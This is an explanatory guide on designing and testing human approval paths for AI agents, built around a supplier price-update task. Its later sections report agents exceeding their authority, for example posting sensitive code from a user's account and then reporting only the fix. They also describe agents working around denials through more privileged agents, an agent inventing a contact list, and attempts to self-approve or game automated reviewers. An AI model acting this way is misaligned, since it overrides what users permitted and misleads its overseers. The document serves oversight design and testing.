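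Before marking the task as finished, the workflow should read all 40 prices. UT Austin recommends keeping a receipt that compares the expected effects with the actual ones, because the agent's own report isn't evidence. Here 38 prices match the list, but item 12 has the colleague's later price and item 30 is waiting for the owner, so a report of "all prices updated" would be wrong about those two.

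### Tying the approval to the exact action

The owner approved more than the old prices, so the workflow should also save the record, the new price and the operation, then compare these three with the call just before running it. If any of them differ, the workflow has to ask the owner for approval again.

In the design described in UT Austin's slides, the software makes this comparison with a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier. The approval also includes who gave it and a random value. The software marks this value as used just before the action runs, so the same approval can't work twice.

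If one single-use approval covered the whole batch of 40 price changes, the first update would use it up and the other 39 would fail. The workflow can instead store a separate hash for each change and mark that hash as used when the database confirms the change.

Comparing the text of a command can miss a change in what the command does. For example, somebody might edit a script after an owner has approved the command that runs it. The open-source agent OpenClaw therefore ties an approval to the exact command, its folder and, where it can, one local script file. If that file changes before the command runs, OpenClaw blocks the command. OpenClaw documents this protection as best-effort, since a script can load other files that the check doesn't cover.

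People's assignments and authority can also change while a task is paused. In the Biometric Update example, an employee needs access to a customer's dashboard. After the approval, the service that grants access checks whether she still works on that account and whether the approver still has authority over the dashboard. It takes the details from the saved record, never from the agent.

The decision also has to match the request it was meant for. In Temporal's example, the workflow accepts a decision only if its ID matches that of the pending request. Without that check, an owner who clicked "approve" in the morning's email could accidentally approve a different list from the afternoon. If people approve requests in a separate system, LangChain advises treating the message that wakes the agent only as a sign that somebody has returned. The agent should look up the decision in that system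 and, if it is still pending, keep waiting without submitting a second request.

Codex's override is similarly narrow. The user picks one action from a list of up to 10 recent denials, and Codex sends it back to the reviewer marked as user-approved for one retry.

The Agents SDK offers a much broader option that approves every later call to the same tool in that run. This approval is saved with the run's state, so it still applies if the run resumes days later. If the owner approved the price-update tool this way, the agent could change prices that weren't on the list without asking again, provided its token allowed it. This option makes more sense for tools that only read data.

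### Denial limits after a refusal

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials. Anthropic lets the agent continue after a block because, if each mistaken block ended the session, even a low error rate would disrupt long tasks. When the agent can continue, a mistaken block usually requires one retry.

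An agent that keeps running into refusals needs a denial limit, a number of refusals after which the system stops it instead of letting it try again. Codex and Claude Code both have one for their automated reviewers:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 10 in the last 50 reviews | 20 in total |
| Where the count applies | One turn, the agent's work on one user message | The whole session |
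| What happens at the limit | Codex interrupts the turn | Auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again |

In both products, an approval between refusals breaks the run of three, so the second limit matters. If the reviewer refuses every sixth request, any 50 consecutive reviews contain at most nine refusals, and Codex would never stop the agent. Claude Code would reach its limit of 20 after 120 reviews. Claude Code's total limit is therefore better for catching occasional refusals over a long session, while Codex's window responds to a sudden increase. The comparison is rough because the two reviewers check different kinds of action.

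Harmless work should rarely reach Claude Code's limit of 20 total blocks by chance, because at the 0.4% rate of wrong blocks in Anthropic's own test, that would take about 5,000 harmless calls on average. But errors tend to cluster, and according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems. Its engineers also describe the limit as a backstop against an overeager or compromised agent. The count alone doesn't show which cause applies, so the person who receives the prompt should look at the blocked actions before approving the next one, which restarts auto mode in Claude Code.

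These limits cover only the automated reviewer's refusals, not a 403 from the supplier database. The price workflow needs its own rule, which can be much stricter. After one 403 for missing write permission, the workflow should move the task to "blocked" and stop sending updates.

### When the reviewer doesn't answer

A timeout blocks the action just as a refusal does, but nobody has judged the request, so the workflow may send it again.

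Automated reviewers can also fail for technical reasons. Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) describes an error in a Microsoft Azure service that left Codex's reviewer without an assessment. Codex denies the action after such failures. Claude Code also denies an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict, and it can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row. A separate limit for faults is sensible because, if the workflow counted them as refusals, a brief outage could stop an agent that had done nothing wrong.

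The deadline for a human reviewer should depend on how long the information stays valid and how quickly the owner usually answers. Sample deadlines range from five minutes in Temporal's example to seven days in Cloudflare's expense workflow. Another Cloudflare example, for scheduling, sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. An owner at lunch would miss a five-minute deadline, and a price list could be out of date after seven days.

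A workflow should record the reminders and escalations it sends as well as what people decide. The workflow in Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* keeps all three in one audit record. If the price request expires at 17:00, the owner can check such a record to see whether a deputy ever received it.

Claude Code uses a much shorter deadline for commands that would delete important folders, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, the terminal prompt shows a two-minute countdown, and pressing any key stops it. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. This avoids repeated two-minute waits when the user has left, although somebody working in another window could easily miss the first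 prompt.

### Runs with no person present

The owner of the nightly price agent has to decide in advance what the agent should do when the database refuses a change. Unattended modes differ in how they handle a refusal.

In Claude Code's March 2026 design, an unattended run ended when it reached the denial limit. In the current version, according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. The job can then finish its other tasks, but an overeager agent also gets more attempts.

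Each retry gives the classifier another chance to miss a bad action. If it independently missed 17% of them, the rate in Anthropic's test of real overeager actions, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% after three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 84% after ten. The real increase is probably smaller, since a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block similar ones. Still, a job with access to important data should stop at the limit, and the organisation can add that rule itself.

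OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* says unattended Codex runs start in a read-only sandbox by default, and the operator sets any wider permissions in advance. OpenClaw's *Codex approval and sandbox modes* says that when OpenClaw uses Codex locally, it turns off both the sandbox's limits and the approval prompts by default so that unattended work can continue. That might suit a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it. The supplier database would still enforce its own permissions, but nobody would review what the agent did on the machine.

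For the nightly price update, it would be better to save the request so that somebody can answer it in the morning. Claude Code supports this through hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in its work. When the agent tries to use a tool, a hook can return "defer", which according to Anthropic ends the turn so that the call can resume later. Codex can also resume an unattended session by its ID, unless the operator chose not to save the session.

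UT Austin's slides recommend that a blocked job save the reason it stopped, a snapshot of the current state and a proposed next action, prepared but not carried out. If the job was updating prices, for example, the owner would find the remaining changes alongside the current prices.

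## How do escalation paths fail, and how can they be tested?

An escalation path can work at every step for one task and still weaken human review of later tasks. If the database's owner approves the 40 price changes and the agent's write access never ends, nothing goes wrong that day. But the next time the agent changes a price, the database won't block the change, so nobody will receive an approval request.

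### Permissions accumulate

People widen an agent's permissions when a prompt interrupts them, and rarely have a similar reason to narrow them again. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of users with a rule, about 24% of all users wrote a very broad one. Users can get the same result by turning the checks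 off, which they do at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session without the usual safeguards.

Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If someone leaves auto mode to check production commands personally, as the Gusto engineer does, an old rule that allows all Python commands will let any Python command run without a prompt or a classifier check.

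Products can limit what "always allow" covers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode uses a list of about 130 commands to determine how much of an approved command to keep in the "always allow" rule. A user who always allows one Git commit therefore permits further commits but not every Git command. This is a reasonable compromise, but a language model generated the list, and a rule that allows running a project's tests also allows whatever somebody later adds to those tests.

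Products can also keep one person's permission choices from affecting another. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the settings in a code repository can't start a session in auto mode or with permission checks off, so a project's author can't use them to turn off the checks for people who download it.

Tokens can accumulate permissions in much the same way. The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with a minimal set of scopes and add others through step-up authorization. Because the client keeps its old scopes when it requests new ones, each new token is at least as broad as the last. An agent that starts with permission to read prices might gain permission to change them in March, to read contracts in April and to edit supplier records in May. In June it would still have all four permissions, even if its only task were to read prices.

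One remedy is to start each task with the minimal scopes instead of the previous task's token. The authorization server should also let earlier consent expire, since some servers reissue an approved scope without prompting the user again. Users also need a way to end access early. Michael and Roesner found that few of the 21 research papers and open-source systems they surveyed let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, though most of the commercial agents they examined did.

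Expiry won't remove every unneeded grant, so somebody should also review the remaining ones regularly. The database's owner could check when the agent last used each grant and remove any unused for, say, 30 days. *Aletheia* (2026) offers a more direct test for coding agents. It translates a project's rules into separate permissions, each for one operation on one resource, so that a sandbox can remove them individually and show which are necessary.

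The same method could work for the price agent on a test database. But if write access and the import queue are each sufficient for the task, the agent can still complete it when either one is removed, so both look unnecessary. The owner should therefore remove one permission and then test the others again.

### Authority gets lost or invented between agents

An agent can give part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. Suppose the purchasing employee asks a coordinating agent to "check the supplier prices for Monday", and the coordinating agent tells a subagent to "update these 40 prices". The employee asked only for a check, but the subagent sees just the instruction to update.

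When a coordinating agent delegates a task in Anthropic's auto mode, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's conversation, so the task would look fully authorised to the classifier. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the subagent receives it, while the user's own words are still available for comparison. It then checks the subagent's actions before the results go back, in case hostile text influenced the subagent midway. The first check can block the work, but the second only adds a warning after the subagent has already acted. Anthropic's published error rates don't cover these two checks separately.

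Limits can be lost even when every agent acts in good faith. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that summarises the user's task and gives a subagent only part of it. The subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs in but not the user. The tool can verify the credential but not what the user originally permitted. If the database's owner approved only the 37 small price changes, the summary could omit that limit.

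A subagent can also have access that the agent instructing it lacks. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. They note that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. An agent that receives a 403 when it tries to change prices, for example, might ask an agent with more access for help, and the prices would then change without a decision from the owner.

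Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and never more than it has. The system should check the agent's authority before every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. If someone revokes a permission midway through a task, the agents using it should stop. The researchers also warn that subagents may keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, so a denial limit needs to stop the subagents too.

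Signing requests solves only part of this. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a prototype that authenticates each request and carries separate evidence of the original permission. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions. It failed the other because it did not force authority to narrow as agents passed it on. In a separate experiment, an authorised agent in the middle of the chain could change the permission and still produce valid evidence, because it held the shared secret key used to create that evidence. Agents should be able to verify a permission without being able to change it.

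*CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons, which are tokens whose holders can add limits but can't remove them. A central service issues a token with only the privileges that the user's request seems to need. When an agent uses the token, the service verifies its signature and limits, then estimates whether the action still fits the original request. That estimate could be wrong about what the user agreed to, the same error that auto mode's classifier makes, but the token's limits would still apply. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes requiring any such system to make every agent's authority cryptographically traceable to a grant from a person.

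Agents can also rely on something that never existed. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

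A note such as "the owner approved the price changes" could spread in the same way, so agents should look up approvals in a record that none of them can write to.

### The request itself misleads

An approval request can be wrong because hostile text influenced the agent or because the agent made a mistake. The main defence against both is to take the request's important facts from the system's own records and label the agent's explanation as unverified.

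Names can also be ambiguous. In the Biometric Update article, when two dashboards match a request, Vuppala has the agent ask the user to choose one. The agent then uses the system's identifier for that dashboard, because a display name can change. In the price task, two suppliers may have similar names, so the request should identify each by record number as well as name.

A request can also be misleading if it contains more than one question. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks and answered every question they asked with "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents then used the expected tool 97.5% of the time (117 of 120 cases) after a simple permission question, but only 65.0% of the time after a question that offered an alternative and 33.3% after a question about timing.

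This isn't surprising, because "yes" doesn't answer "Should I change all 40 prices or only the 37 small ones?" But in every case where the agent did act, it used the tool for the action originally proposed in the scenario. Someone who meant to choose the alternative could therefore approve the original action by accident. Buttons that name each choice, such as "approve all 40" and "approve only these 37", prevent this.

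Login links are especially risky because people expect to enter secrets after opening them. Besides the safeguards described earlier, the Model Context Protocol requires the client to show which server sent the request. The protocol also forbids servers from requesting passwords or keys through ordinary forms, so users can treat any such form as suspicious.

These rules don't help much if the user doesn't recognise a false domain. A company can give reviewers a fixed address for its approval system and tell them to open that instead of following links in messages. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, also help. The device will use the key only on the site it belongs to, so a lookalike page can't collect it.

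### The path is bypassed or nobody answers

Many harmful actions never produce a refusal, because the agent already has technical access. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents with such access exceed what the user asked for. The study turned 44 real incidents into 286 tasks in which both authorised and unauthorised actions were possible. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked.

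The researchers ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning and three harnesses, 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would count this run as a success. Of all completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action.

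In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than with malicious instructions (17.6%). More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, level of reasoning and type of work. Asking may still not have made agents more careful, because they may ask more often when a task's limits are obvious. The 14.0% figure shows that an agent can ask about one thing and then do something else without permission.

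The most reliable remedy is to remove the agent's access to any action that needs a person's decision, so that any attempt is denied. Clear rules help with the rest. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. But Kimi K3 broke a written rule in 13 of 100 sessions in the continuation audits, which is a reason not to rely on rules alone.

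An agent may be able to approve its own request, for example if it controls the browser or email account where the reviewer clicks "approve". Vuppala recommends that high-risk approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check. Auto mode's default rules block changes to the agent's own permission settings, and OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its automated reviewer. A company should also make sure the agent can't use any account that can approve requests.

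Finally, a request can reach the right queue and stay there unanswered. If an owner receives 20 requests a day and answers 15, 50 will be waiting after ten working days. OpenCode avoids a queue in unattended runs by automatically rejecting every request, including those that should be approved. The benchmarks provide little evidence about this problem because their simulated users always reply, and an agent that behaves well when someone answers may behave differently after hours without a reply.

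### A test plan

An organisation can test its escalation path by causing denials on purpose in a copy of the real system. For the price task, the copy would be a test database with dummy suppliers. Before the test, the testers should use the earlier triage questions to decide the right response to each denial.

Vuppala suggests three test runs that make a good start. In the first, the agent follows the normal approval path, and the testers confirm that the user can open what the approver granted. In the second, the agent tries to grant the access directly, and the system should refuse. In the third, the connection fails after the system has saved the request, and a retry shouldn't create a second request. All three begin with the same valid login, but only an approver's decision should change anyone's access.

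A fuller test would use these measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Asks when it should | Share of denials needing a person that lead to a request |
| Asks needlessly | Share of other denials that lead to a request |
| Works around the denial | Share of denials after which the agent tries an unauthorised route |
| Bad requests caught | Share of planted bad requests that reviewers refuse |
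| Good requests refused | Share of known good requests that reviewers refuse |
| Time to decision | Median and slowest 10%, including unanswered requests |
| Duplicate effects | Share of resumed tasks that repeat a change |
| Leftover access | Share of grants that still work after the task ends |

Suppose testers cause 100 denials to measure how often the agent asks for help, and 40 of those denials need a person. The agent asks in 30 of those 40 cases and in 15 of the other 60, so it asks 75% of the time when it should and 25% of the time when it shouldn't. A third of its 45 requests waste someone's time.

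Reporting these two rates separately is better than combining them. In Pochampally's study, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of judgments where human annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. A company worried about damage might prefer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while one with overworked reviewers might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol. Trinh and colleagues combine recall and precision into one score, which is convenient for training but hides this tradeoff.

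The agent has to do the task in the test, not just say what it would do. All ten models in Pochampally's study asked less often when they used tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the study doesn't show what caused the drop. The results are still a strong reason not to choose an agent based on a questionnaire.

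Some test cases should come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether anyone can undo the change, because an agent could otherwise score well while missing most of the differences that matter. Pochampally showed this with a simple keyword rule, written after seeing the scenarios. The rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed between the two cases in only 9 of 48 such pairs.

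The testers should also repeat each case, because models are inconsistent. Depending on the model, between 52.6% and 93.6% of Pochampally's scenarios produced the same answer all five times. Changing the format of the question moved one model's rate of acting by 52.5 percentage points, so the company should rerun the test after changing the model or its instructions.

People won't always agree on the right response. Pochampally's three annotators were unanimous on only 79 of 156 scenarios. For access requests, the resource's owner should settle such disagreements before the test starts.

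**How carefully reviewers decide.** The approval rate can't show this. Using p for the share of requests that are bad and d for the share of those that the reviewer catches, as before, and assuming that the reviewer approves every good request, the approval rate is

1 − p × d.

Claude Code users' 97% approval rate is compatible with very different situations:

| Bad requests | Share caught | Approval rate | Bad requests approved per 1,000 |
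|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 97% | 30 |
| 22% | 13.6% | 97% | 190 |

The last row uses the detection rate from Anthropic's study of paid testers. Someone who refused 3% of requests at random would also have a 97% approval rate.

Planted requests solve this problem because the testers know which ones are bad. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 bad requests, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 70% to 97%. That interval is wide, but all of it is above the roughly 55% at which asking became worthwhile in the earlier cost example. If they catch 90 of 100, the interval narrows to 83% to 94%.

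Planted requests should be rare, so that they don't make reviewers unusually alert. But if only 2% of requests are planted, an owner who receives five requests a week would need nearly four years to receive 1,000 requests, of which 20 would be planted. A company will probably have to combine results from several reviewers, or plant more requests and accept that the measured detection rate will be somewhat too high. It should tell reviewers that such tests happen, and make sure that approving a planted request does nothing.

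Any measure of how long decisions take must include unanswered requests. Suppose reviewers answer 40 of 100 requests within ten minutes and never answer the other 60. The median for answered requests is under ten minutes, but most requests never got a decision. Testers should therefore also report how many requests expire and whether each expired request reached a deputy.

After the task resumes, testers should interrupt the agent at several points, including just after the database makes a change but before it confirms it. They should then compare the database's history with the list of approved changes, because the agent's report may miss a duplicate. If 30 interrupted runs produce no duplicates, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. If 300 runs produce none, the upper limit falls to about 1%. These runs need no human reviewer, so they should be easy to repeat.

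To check that access really ends, the testers should try to use each grant after the task is over and confirm that the database rejects the attempt. Checking a list of active grants may not be enough, since the list may be incomplete: a token obtained through an exchange can outlast the original. The tests should include tasks that crashed, expired or ended in a refusal, because the step that removes access may never have run. Repeating the check a week later would also find access that a background process has renewed.
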